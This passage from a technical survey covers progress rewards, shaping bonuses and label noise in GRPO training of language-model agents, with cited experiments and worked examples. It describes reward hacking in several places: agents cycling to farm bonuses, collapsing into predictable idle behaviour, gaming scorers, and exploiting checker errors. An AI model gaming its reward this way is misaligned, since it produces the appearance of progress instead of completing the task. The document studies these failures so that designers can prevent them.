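The final label gives 0 to both of B's useful changes and to its mistake. The milestone column follows BEACON's rule, in which the step that completes a milestone gets full credit and each earlier step, back to the previous milestone, gets 5% less than the step after it. B therefore earns credit for its first three steps but gets no penalty for undoing its work. Only the change in progress scores step 4 as worse than doing nothing.

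Now suppose B turns Gym off again. Rewarding the change in progress adds another 1/3, which cancels the 1/3 deducted earlier, so B gains nothing from the detour. A milestone detector that responds every time Gym goes from on to off would reward B twice, and the agent could keep switching the alarm on and off to collect more. Rewarding only the first time prevents this, but the agent still loses no reward for undoing the work. *MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers milestones by comparing successful and failed rollouts, and its rule also ignores movement away from a milestone. It relies instead on a separate penalty for approaching states that only failed rollouts visited.

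The reward could also be based on the level of progress after each step instead of the change. After turning Gym off, B would then receive 2/3 for every further step, even if it did nothing. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues tried this with TEV. The average score was the same, at 0.29, but the share of tasks solved in five attempts fell from 0.11 to 0.06, and more rollouts filled the model's context before submitting anything.

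### From progress labels to advantages

The easiest way to use progress in GRPO is to add it to each rollout's score before comparing rollouts within the group. ProCredit gives progress a weight of 0.5, so A scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and B scores 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17. If A and B are the whole group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as with the final label alone.

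The progress label does matter when every rollout fails. If B is grouped only with a rollout that read the list and stopped, the final label alone gives both an advantage of 0, while adding the progress label gives B +1 and the other −1. GRPO magnifies small score differences, so an error in the progress label has its full effect in these groups.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, adding progress to the rollout's score had little effect. Success went from 66.3% to 65.4% with the smallest model, from 72.8% to 74.8% with the middle one and from 75.0% to 76.4% with the largest. ProCredit's gain came from a second term, which gives each step its own advantage:

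step term = final label + 0.5 × (final progress − progress before the step) − group average

The group average is the mean of the first two parts over all steps of all rollouts of the task. Adding the step term to the rollout's own advantage gives these totals for the pair:

| Step | Final label only (A, B) | With the step term (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.83, −1.50 |
| 2 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.83, −1.50 |
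| 3 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.67, −1.67 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.50, −1.83 |
| 5 | +1.00, −1.00 | +1.33, −1.67 |

With the final label alone, the advantages for the three shared steps cancel out. With the step term, the first two steps get a net +0.33, and the step where B undid its work gets the largest penalty. Reading the list gets as much credit as setting the alarm because the formula counts all the progress still to come. B's useful steps still have negative totals because the rollout failed.

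Many systems discount later rewards, for example by 5% per step. In ProCredit, this meant each extra turn reduced the credit given to earlier turns, even if it was needed. Success fell by 3, 10 and 13 points at the three model sizes. On hard tasks, the mid-sized model's rollouts shrank from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate on those tasks fell from 19% to 10%. BEACON also discounts by 5% and still does well, perhaps because it counts only the steps up to the next milestone and ALFWorld tasks are shorter.

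Systems also differ in what they compare a step with. BEACON compares it with the average step in rollouts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure doesn't affect the comparison. BlueLM-GUI compares each mark with the others in its own rollout. If one step in a ten-step rollout is useful and the rest are harmless, the useful one gets +3 before weighting, but if all ten are useful, none gets any extra credit.

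### When the labels repay their cost

Progress labels can use computation that would otherwise go to more training. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this on mathematics problems in *ARE DENSE REWARDS WORTH THEIR TOKENS IN GRPO?*. Their main progress label estimates the chance of success from a given point in an answer. They cut each answer at five points, had the policy write four continuations from each point, and rewarded each segment for the change in the share of continuations that ended correctly. With 8 problems and 8 answers per problem, a single update needed 1,280 continuations, which made up 91% of the generated tokens. On the same token budget, training with the progress reward completed 50 updates, compared with 584 for plain GRPO.

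The ranking of the two methods depended on whether they were compared at equal updates, tokens or training time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the progress reward led by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but trailed by 14.3 points after the same number of tokens and by 7.8 after the same training time. The time gap is smaller because a graphics processor can generate many continuations at once, and training doesn't process them. With one continuation per cut instead of four, the progress reward still trailed by 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time.

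Singh and colleagues also gave four versions of the progress reward the same training time as plain GRPO, and none did better. The closest two scored 1.1 points lower, although one of those results was too uncertain to rule out a small gain. Training with a small value model, which needs no continuations, gave a score 0.7 points higher than plain GRPO for the same number of tokens, but 0.7 points lower for the same training time.

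Choosing which problems to train on was a better use of computation. Training on those with a predicted success rate closest to 50% gained 1.7 and 0.8 points on two of the six models, using the same number of tokens. Even this gain came mostly from faster early learning, since plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point. A designer should therefore tune the ordinary method before adding extra labels.

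These results come from models of up to 4 billion parameters and answers of up to 768 tokens, on problems that the policy could already solve often enough for a final label to work. For agents, sampling continuations would usually take even more work, because the environment has to return to its earlier state at every cut. *PROGRM* points out that many app simulators can't do this quickly, if at all.

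Rerunning a check generates no tokens, so it uses very different resources. After six hours of training on four GPUs, ProCredit's smallest model completed 70.4% of its development tasks, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. TEV's training steps took 9.0 GPU-hours with progress rewards and 16.7 with a final label, probably because with progress rewards, fewer groups had equal rewards and needed replacing.

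Progress labels are therefore most likely to be worth adding when existing checks in the environment can supply them and there are many groups in which every attempt fails but some get further than others. They are least likely to be worth adding when the policy already produces groups with both successes and failures, and each label requires many extra samples. Labels from judges and learned models fall in between. A fair comparison gives plain GRPO the same total compute, including what the judge uses.

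### What makes a progress label valid

A valid progress label meets four conditions:

1. It rises only when the agent makes real progress.
2. It falls when the agent loses progress.
3. It gives nothing for idle activity.
4. It reaches its top value only when the task succeeds.

Designers can test all four conditions before training. TEV follows a reference solution step by step and requires the progress score to rise to 1, with partly finished work scoring strictly between 0 and 1. It also runs 14 attempts to game the scorer, all of which must score 0, and keeps the scorer's code separate from the final checker's so that the two don't share a bug. To test the second condition, a designer can delete finished work and confirm that the score drops.

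The third condition requires an untouched workspace to score 0. Shen and colleagues reject any task where an empty submission passes a test, and ProCredit leaves out checks that pass at the start. Activity can also earn credit in less obvious ways, as in VeriGate, which credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose two wrong answers have four and eight steps, and every step scores 0.5. Their first steps get 2 and 4, so the longer answer gets more credit although its steps are no better. Subtracting the group average doesn't remove this difference.

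ProCredit itself doesn't fully meet the fourth condition. Suppose the alarm task also has a check that no other alarm changes. That check passes at the start, so it doesn't count towards progress. An agent that makes all three requested changes but also deletes another alarm would get full progress and fail the task. In TEV, an agent can also get full progress without success if it finishes the work but never submits it.

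Both systems limit the damage by keeping a separate reward of 1 for success. In TEV, a successful rollout gets 1.25 and a failed one gets at most 0.25, so any success outscores any failure. A policy that succeeds less often can still earn a higher average reward if its failed rollouts score higher.

BlueLM-GUI's rollout score has no such guarantee. It averages the share of necessary subgoals reached and the ratio of necessary subgoals to steps taken. On a task with four subgoals, an agent that succeeds in eight steps gets (1 + 4/8) / 2 = 0.75. An agent that gives up after one useless step gets (0 + 4/1) / 2 = 2, because the printed formula puts no upper limit on the ratio. The accompanying text describes the ratio as a measure of how many steps were needed, which suggests a share that can't exceed 1. Even with that limit, an agent that reached one subgoal in its first step and then quit would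 get (1/4 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.63, more than the 0.60 for completing the task in 20 steps.

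## Keeping progress labels from displacing the goal

An agent rewarded for progress as well as success may learn to collect the progress reward without finishing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around the starting point because each lap earned more reward.

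### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, such as the share of the work done so far. The bonus for a step is then:

bonus = γ × Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before it)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 when later rewards count in full. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and that no other form of bonus guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

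The change in progress from the alarm example has this form, with γ = 1, so undoing a step and repeating it earned nothing there. In Klassen's version, a cyclist travels along a short road and each step earns −1. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the cyclist can gain by going back and forth forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, the same round trip earns −2, as it does without a bonus.

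Without discounting, the bonuses over a whole rollout add up to Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If all rollouts start in the same state and the final potential is always the same, every total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. With discounting, the expected future reward of each action falls by the potential of the state where the agent takes it. This reduction is the same for every action available in that state, so the best action remains the best.

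The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state, not on the policy. Without discounting, every rollout must also reach a final state that gives no further reward, and the potential there must be fixed, usually at 0. In the alarm example, a rollout that makes two of the three changes and then stops has collected 2/3. Moving to a final state with a potential of 0 takes the 2/3 away, so the rollout's total is the same as if it had done nothing. A designer who scores whole rollouts and follows the theorem exactly therefore gets no signal from groups in which every rollout fails.

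Hu and colleagues give this as their reason for letting TEV's agents keep the credit for their final progress. Doing so changes the objective. They calculate that, with their weight of 0.25, the less successful of two policies can earn more reward only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and its failures average 90% progress, while another succeeds 20% of the time and its failures average 10% progress. The less successful policy earns about 0.33 on average and the more successful one 0.27.

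By the same calculation, a weight of 0.01 lowers the limit from 20 percentage points to about one, so it seems a designer can make such a bonus as safe as necessary by making it small.

### Why a small bonus doesn't stay small

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so when every rollout in a group fails, the size of a progress bonus doesn't affect the advantage. Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail and one of them earns a bonus of 0.1. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so the rollout with the bonus gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 ≈ +1.73. With a bonus of 0.001, the numerator and denominator are both a hundred times smaller, so the advantage is still +1.73. A rollout that succeeds while three others fail gets the same advantage, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73.

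In general, let s be the progress of one failed rollout and λ the weight:

advantage = (λs − λ × mean of s) ÷ (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) ÷ standard deviation of s

The weight cancels out unless the bonuses are about as small as the constant, often 0.000001, that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The shaping theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns expected total reward, while GRPO rescales the rewards separately for each group.

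Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied the consequences in 74 preregistered arms, which are training runs with predictions recorded in advance. The title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent built to minimise surprise doesn't stay in a dark room. Wang's agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and most of them played the household game ALFWorld. At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program scored the prediction, and the agent received 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. These bonuses totalled at most 0.1 per rollout, compared with 10 for completing the task.

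Outside an artificial environment where the agents barely learned anyway, all eleven runs that kept this bonus and the ordinary division collapsed. The agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and completing no tasks. The success rate first reached zero at training step 30 for the smallest model, step 85 for the middle one and step 65 for the largest. Runs with groups of 4, 8 and 16 all collapsed, as did runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which finished with success rates of 0% or 1%.

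When all the rollouts in a group fail, they differ mainly in their bonuses, so training favours familiar, predictable situations. The agent then completes fewer tasks, which produces more all-fail groups and reinforces the collapse. Wang's software also pooled the steps from all four rollouts, up to 200 values, before normalising them. A single normalised value can be much further from the mean in a pool of 200 than in a pool of four, and the advantages reached 5 to 9 in absolute value.

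To find the cause, Wang removed one ingredient at a time. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 games. Each rate comes from one run and has a margin of error of about 8 points.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Final label only | Yes | 42.9% |
| With prediction bonus | Yes | 0.7% |
| With prediction bonus, all-fail groups dropped | Yes | 40.7% |
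| With prediction bonus | No | 52.9% |
| Final label only | No | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the bonus still had no measurable benefit. The same happened in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In its smaller version, success during training was 60.4% without the bonus, 1.0% with it, and 59.4% with the bonus but no division. Single runs with PPO, with the leave-one-out baseline and with normalisation over the whole batch also avoided collapse, but GiGPO, which keeps the division within groups, collapsed.

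The fix prevented collapse only if it was applied early. Wang switched off the division in one collapsed agent 70 steps after its success had reached zero. The advantages shrank to about 0.1, but all eleven later checkpoints still scored zero.

Wang also used the same predictions as ordinary training text instead of as part of the reward. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training on the correct predictions raised average success over three runs from 44.1% to 59.5%. But training on random words instead gave 87.1% in one run, so the gain didn't come from learning to predict. With the largest model, two of three runs on correct predictions fell to zero success, so moving a signal out of the reward isn't automatically safe either.

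### Which bonuses are dangerous

Wang's criterion concerns variance within the group. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a bonus is dangerous to the extent that it keeps differing between rollouts and those differences dominate the advantages. Suppose the bonuses in a group of eight have a standard deviation of 0.03. If one rollout succeeds, the final labels have a standard deviation of 0.33, and a bonus difference of 0.03 changes an advantage by only about 0.09. If every rollout fails, the same difference changes an advantage by 1.

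A bonus affects training through its differences between rollouts, not its average size. Wang rewarded one agent for reporting confidence. Nearly every rollout soon earned the same bonus, so training had little difference to amplify, and the agent scored 38.6%, within the margin of error of the baseline. Another agent, rewarded for improving its prediction accuracy, kept earning different bonuses across rollouts and scored 32.1%.

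Variance alone doesn't cause a collapse, however. When Wang replaced the prediction score with random noise of equal variance, success during training fell from 49.5% to 23.4% but not to zero. An agent can learn to raise its prediction score by staying where its predictions come true, but it can't learn to influence random noise. Every bonus that caused a collapse had lasting variance and could be raised by the policy itself. Two other bonuses had both properties and didn't cause a collapse, so the properties are a warning sign but don't reliably predict one.

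Designers can monitor how much of the spread in each group comes from the bonus, although Wang didn't record this. Wang tested a simpler alarm that goes off when the policy's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate and its rollouts use at least 95% of the allowed steps. The alarm went off 13 to 73 steps before three collapses that Wang had not used to set the thresholds, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. For a progress label, the equivalent sign would be that progress rises while success stays flat or falls.

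These results come from one family of models and about a quarter of the usual training budget, and most arms had a single run. The bonus also had little to do with the task, and it broke a condition of the shaping theorem because its potential depended on the policy's own predictions. ProCredit and TEV base their rewards on measured progress on the task, and both improved success with the division in place. Amplification also gives those systems a strong signal when every rollout fails. But it magnifies whatever the bonus measures, so it does the most damage when an agent can raise the bonus without getting closer to the goal.

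### Filtering on the wrong quantity

Discarding all-fail groups, as DAPO does, should remove the problem, but a progress bonus can stop the filter from catching them. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, examined a setting in verl, an open-source training library, that controls what the filter compares. If the filter compares final labels, it drops every all-fail group. If it compares total scores, small differences in bonus make most all-fail groups look informative, so they stay in the batch. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom advantages".

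Yu trained models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of up to 0.3 for length. The penalty also applied to wrong answers, so the shortest of them scored best. The table shows accuracy after 40 updates. The first column of results averages four runs, and the others are single runs.

| Groups dropped | GSM8K, 1.5B model | GSM8K, no division | MATH, 7B model | MATH, 7B, no division |
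|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Equal total scores | 4.0% | 74.7% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Equal final labels | 75.4% | 73.8% | 64.7% | 66.5% |

The smaller model started at about 71.5%. Under both unsafe settings, its answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens, too short to work through a problem. Before training collapsed, the filter on total scores dropped about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, while the filter on final labels dropped 16 to 24. The filter on total scores dropped all 32 only after the collapse had made every answer identical.

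Yu confirmed the effect with verl's own DAPO trainer by changing only whether it compared total scores or final labels. Accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0% with total scores and rose from 71.4% to 76.3% with final labels. The software gave no warning, but there was one visible sign. The trainer never had to sample extra problems to refill a batch when it compared total scores, but it did in 29 of 40 updates when it compared final labels. The published DAPO recipe uses final labels, so the problem comes from combining another setting with a bonus.

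The effect of a bonus also depends on what it encourages. Yu tested two other bonuses in one run each, rewarding long wrong answers instead of short ones in the first and wrong answers with the expected formatting in the second. Neither bonus caused a collapse within 40 updates. Long or well-formatted attempts can still contain a correct solution, which one-token attempts usually can't.

### Rewards for activity and appearance

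Progress labels often reward activity because it is easy to detect. Suppose a software agent earns 0.1 for editing a file and 1 for passing the tests. On a hard bug, four rollouts fail, and only one of them edits a file. After rewards are normalized across the group, that rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, even if the edit is useless. Once the agent has learned to edit a file in every rollout, the bonuses are equal and provide no training signal, even though the agent hasn't learned to fix the bug.

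Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also tried to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in whole code repositories. Those runs eventually became stable, but the model still didn't learn. When the reward is above zero but the success rate is flat, Verma advises checking whether the model can reach a solution at all. If it can't, rewarding more activity won't help.

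*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of two rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. One was a 0/1 label for the final answer. The other gave up to 0.45 extra for a clearly marked answer, recognisable units and well-formed fractions, subtracted 0.25 for breaking a conservation law, and capped the total at 1.

Yang's worked example has eight answers to a problem whose solution is 19.6 newtons. Four are correct and reach the cap. The table shows the four wrong answers, with advantages recalculated from Yang's rewards. The last column shows what would happen if they formed their own group.

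| Wrong answer | Reward | Advantage among all eight | Advantage among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | +1.23 |
| 42.0, with a fraction | 0.30 | −0.83 | +0.31 |
| 19.8, with units | 0.25 | −0.96 | 0 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.59 | −1.54 |

The answer of 19.8 is just outside the 1% tolerance, yet it gets a larger penalty than a neatly presented 42.0. With the 0/1 label, all four wrong answers would get −1 in the mixed group and 0 in the group of failures. Yang found that the multi-part reward changed the order of 14.3% of pairs of answers in the same group, and that both answers were wrong in 87% of those pairs.

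After 60 updates, the 0/1 label gave better results than the multi-part reward on three of four sets of open-ended problems, by 8.9, 4.9 and 6.4 percentage points. The multi-part reward was better by 0.7 points on the fourth set and by up to 0.6 points on multiple-choice questions. The comparison used one run of each. On the set with the 8.9-point gap, repeated runs with the 0/1 label had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so that gap could be partly chance. The standard deviation was below 2 points on the sets with gaps of 4.9 and 6.4 points.

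Extra rewards can help. Verma reports that a search agent trained only on the quality of its answers collapsed, while one trained with a multi-part reward did not. A designer should therefore compare agents trained with and without extra rewards on the final label, instead of assuming that either approach is better.

### Choosing a safeguard

Dropping the division by the standard deviation has the broadest support. It prevented collapse in Wang's agents and in Yu's mathematics runs at both model sizes. It also makes the bonus's weight matter again. In a group of four, a lone bonus of 0.1 gives an advantage of +0.075, compared with +0.75 for a lone success. But real progress in an all-fail group also gets only a small advantage. The protection may be weaker when nearly every group fails, because Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients and can enlarge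 small signals again.

Normalising the bonus separately from the final label worked poorly. Wang's two runs with this method scored 27.9% and 32.1%, both below the baseline, and Verma also lists it as a failure.

A designer who keeps the division can filter groups on the final label. Yu's results strongly support this, and Wang's single run ended close to the baseline. However, the filter discards the groups that progress labels are meant to help, so the labels can only refine comparisons in groups that already contain a success. In Wang's run, the filter removed between 23% and 77% of the training samples at each update.

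Giving bonuses only to successful rollouts also leaves no differences to amplify when every rollout in a group fails. Yu cites a study of the ACOER method that proposed this after length penalties on wrong answers caused GRPO to collapse. Verma recommends it when an agent exploits a multi-part reward. The approach suits secondary aims, such as shorter answers or fewer tool calls, but it can't reward partial progress. When every rollout succeeds, dividing by the group's standard deviation still magnifies small differences. If one of four correct answers earns a tiny bonus for brevity, its advantage is +1.73, which may push the policy towards answers that are too short.

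Withdrawing the bonus early has the weakest support, and a designer can't know in advance when it is safe to do so. In one of Wang's runs, the bonus reached zero while the agent was still improving, and the agent finished at 40.1%, compared with 49.5% for the baseline on the same measure. With a slower schedule, the agent began to collapse when the bonus weight was still about 0.068, and it did not recover during about 30 final steps with almost no bonus.

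Exact progress, as in TEV, is the only one of these options that keeps a strong signal in groups where every attempt fails and directs that signal towards the goal. It works only for tasks whose correct intermediate states are known. Hu and colleagues try to game the scorer, and they also damage a correct result in specific ways to check that the matching part of the score falls. Their comparisons don't include a run without the division, so it is unclear how much of TEV's gain over the final label depended on amplification.

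## Allowing for random errors in the label

Even a repaired checker makes some mistakes, and their effect on training depends on whether the policy can influence them. With a random error, the chance of a wrong label depends only on whether the rollout actually succeeded. For example, if the test server sometimes drops a test, a wrong patch might have a 5% chance of passing, however it is written. Most real checkers instead make the same errors on similar answers, and the policy may learn to trigger them. Studying random errors, the simpler case, shows how much harm noise does by itself.

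### How random errors change an update

Let p be the share of rollouts that truly succeed and q the share that the checker marks 1. With random errors, as noted earlier:

q = false-positive rate + J × p

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both subtract the group mean, which is close to q in a large group. Before any division, the average advantages are:

- true success: (1 − false-negative rate) − q = J × (1 − p)
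- true failure: false-positive rate − q = −J × p

A perfect checker would give good rollouts 1 − p and bad rollouts −p once the mean is subtracted. With random errors, every rollout, good or bad, has a chance of getting a 1 that is at least the false-positive rate, and subtracting the mean removes this shared amount. On average, this leaves the perfect checker's values multiplied by J, so the average update points in the right direction but is smaller.

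GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size again. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the average GRPO update by:

J × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

On the hard tasks from the audit example, the policy succeeds 2% of the time, and the checker has 5% false positives and 10% false negatives. J is therefore 0.85, and q is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.067. The standard deviation of the label is 0.14 with a perfect checker and 0.25 with this one. The factor is 0.85 × 0.14 / 0.25 ≈ 0.48, so learning starts at about 48% of its speed with a perfect checker, even though J is 0.85.

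The table shows the same calculation at other success rates, and with each kind of error alone.

| True success rate | Both errors | Only 5% false positives | Only 10% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 52% | 95% |
| 50% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| 98% | 37% | 97% | 39% |

When nearly every rollout fails, most of the 1s are false positives, and they inflate the standard deviation. False negatives have the same effect when nearly every rollout succeeds, because they then make up most of the 0s.

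Dr. GRPO skips the division, so its average update keeps 85% of the size it would have without label errors. But the errors widen the spread of the advantages from 0.14 to 0.25, so individual updates fluctuate more. With either rule, matching the signal-to-noise ratio of error-free labels takes more than four times as many rollouts (roughly (1/0.48)²).

The factor is also the correlation between the label and true success, which is the r in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound on reward hacking. A designer can therefore estimate it directly from a random sample of rollouts that have trusted labels.

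### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how the success rate changes during training. In their simplest model, the policy chooses between a good answer and a bad one, and its only adjustable parameter is the log of the odds of success. Written for the success rate p, the equation is:

rate of change of p = learning rate × [J ÷ √(q(1 − q))] × [p(1 − p)]²

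The middle factor is the average gap between the advantage of a success and that of a failure. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice, first in the slope that the update follows and again when the change in log-odds becomes a change in p. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

- If J is above 0, the success rate rises towards 100%.
- If J is 0, successes and failures are equally likely to get a 1, and there is no systematic change.
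- If J is below 0, failures get a 1 more often than successes, and the success rate falls towards zero.

Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate", because errors delay the final result without changing it. In the running example, errors slow learning most when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. Integrating the equation shows that the success rate takes about 1.5 times as long to climb from 2% to 50% as it would with a perfect checker. The low success rate itself slows learning much more than the errors do. Even with a perfect checker, the success rate grows about 46 times faster at 50% than at 2%.

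The rule of thumb that training takes twice as long at J = 0.5 ignores the standard deviation. If both error rates are 25%, the rule is right for a policy that succeeds half the time. For a policy that succeeds 2% of the time, training with the same checker takes about six times as long.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. The model scored 12.8% on held-out problems before training.

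| J | False positives | False negatives | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The order matches the theory, but the runs stopped after 1,410 updates, so we can't tell whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. The collapse in the last row was much faster than predicted. By the equation, the decline should have started at about an eighth of the speed of the improvement in the run with 70% false negatives. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote answers that exceeded the length limit. Those answers scored 0 even if they were on the right track, which would have lowered J further.

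### Why experiments disagree about the cost

Four other studies added random errors to training and reached different conclusions about how much harm they do.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed. In some runs, they flipped the results of a whole group of 16 rollouts at once, and in others they flipped each rollout's results separately.

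In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained with PPO on mathematics and flipped the rewards question by question. El Mansouri and colleagues also used mathematics but flipped the label of each answer independently. The table compares some of the results. The figures for Lv and colleagues come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Study | Model and task | Errors | J | Without errors | With errors |
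|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 10% of groups flipped | 0.8 | 90.0% | 89.4% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 10% of rollouts flipped | 0.8 | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40% of questions flipped | 0.2 | 75.9% | 72.0% |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 0.7 | 52.2% | 39.5% |
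| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% false positives, 40% false negatives | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% |

J doesn't predict the loss from one study to the next. The largest loss in the table comes at J = 0.7, and the smallest at J = 0.3.

Part of the difference comes from whether errors flip the labels of whole groups or of single rollouts. Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage but keeps its size. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update is 0.9 − 0.1 = 80% of its clean size, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't shrink it further. An all-fail group flips from all 0s to all 1s and still gives no signal. If each rollout's label instead flips independently with 10% probability, about 81% of all-fail groups of 16 contain at least one false success. A lone false success gets an advantage of +3.9, so groups that should have no effect push the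 policy in random directions.

This helps explain how training can still work when 40% of labels are flipped, if the flips affect whole questions. In Plesner and colleagues' larger set of runs, flipping 15% of groups lowered the best score by 0.8 points (95% interval from a drop of 2.6 to a gain of 1.0). The drop was 2 points at 30%, 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, where J is 0, the best score was higher than the starting score. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for an answer without code, so training could still teach the model to submit code.

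El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, label errors make the final success rate strictly lower than it would be with clean labels. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and errors weaken only the reward. In the earlier example of Mroueh's rule, with β = 1 and a starting success rate of 5%, a perfect checker raised the success rate to about 31%. With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, it settles at about 26%, and longer training doesn't close the gap. Rad's and Plesner's teams used no KL penalty, but El Mansouri's did.

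Clipping may matter too. Rad and colleagues calculate that it has no first-order effect when updates are small. But El Mansouri's team trained without it, and Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised the result with noisy labels by about 6 points. Some of the large losses may therefore come partly from unstable training, not only from the label errors.

The amount of training also affects the comparison, since a model that learns more slowly can look like a worse learner if both runs stop early. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more computation removes the gap between noisy and clean labels. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, added false positives and false negatives to the labels, and increased the number of rollouts per problem. The gap persisted,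 and each increase helped less than the one before. This result is still consistent with the idea that noise only delays learning. Larger groups of rollouts average out fluctuations, but they don't restore the average update to the size it would have with clean labels, so the policy still improves less in a given number of updates. Training for more updates would test the idea more directly.

Models also differ in ways that these formulas leave out. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' setup with 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. But some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards. A designer can measure J before training, but needs a short trial run to learn how much noise a particular model tolerates.

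### Correcting the update

If a designer knows the error rates, it is possible to undo their average effect. Cai and colleagues derive two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces each label with:

corrected label = (label − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, a label of 1 becomes 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and a label of 0 becomes −0.05/0.85 ≈ −0.06. A true success averages 0.9 × 1.12 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 1, and a true failure averages 0.05 × 1.12 − 0.95 × 0.06 = 0 (before rounding). The corrected label is right on average, but it doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It also multiplies random fluctuations by 1/0.85 here, and by ten if J is 0.1.

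The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It weights the slope of each rollout so that true successes cancel out on average and only true failures leave a net push. With a false-negative rate of 10%, weights of +0.1 for a rollout marked 1 and −0.9 for one marked 0 do this:

- true success: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0
- true failure: 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = −0.85

Making failures less likely makes successes more likely, so the average update is J times the slope of the success rate. The calculation doesn't use the false-positive rate to set the weights, but that rate still affects the size of the update.

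To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues send about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejects to a small model. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model finds 5 correct ones among 60 of the rejected answers. That suggests about 50 of the 600 rejected answers are correct, which gives a false-negative rate of 50/(400 + 50), or about 11%. The estimate assumes that the 400 accepted answers are correct, which is reasonable for answer matching but not for most test suites.

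Gupta and Joshi report that, with real checkers, the two corrections scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the plain reward. In an artificial test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. Uncorrected errors also hurt performance outside the training task, with Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, falling from 73.9% to 43.9%.

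#### Why normalisation can cancel a correction

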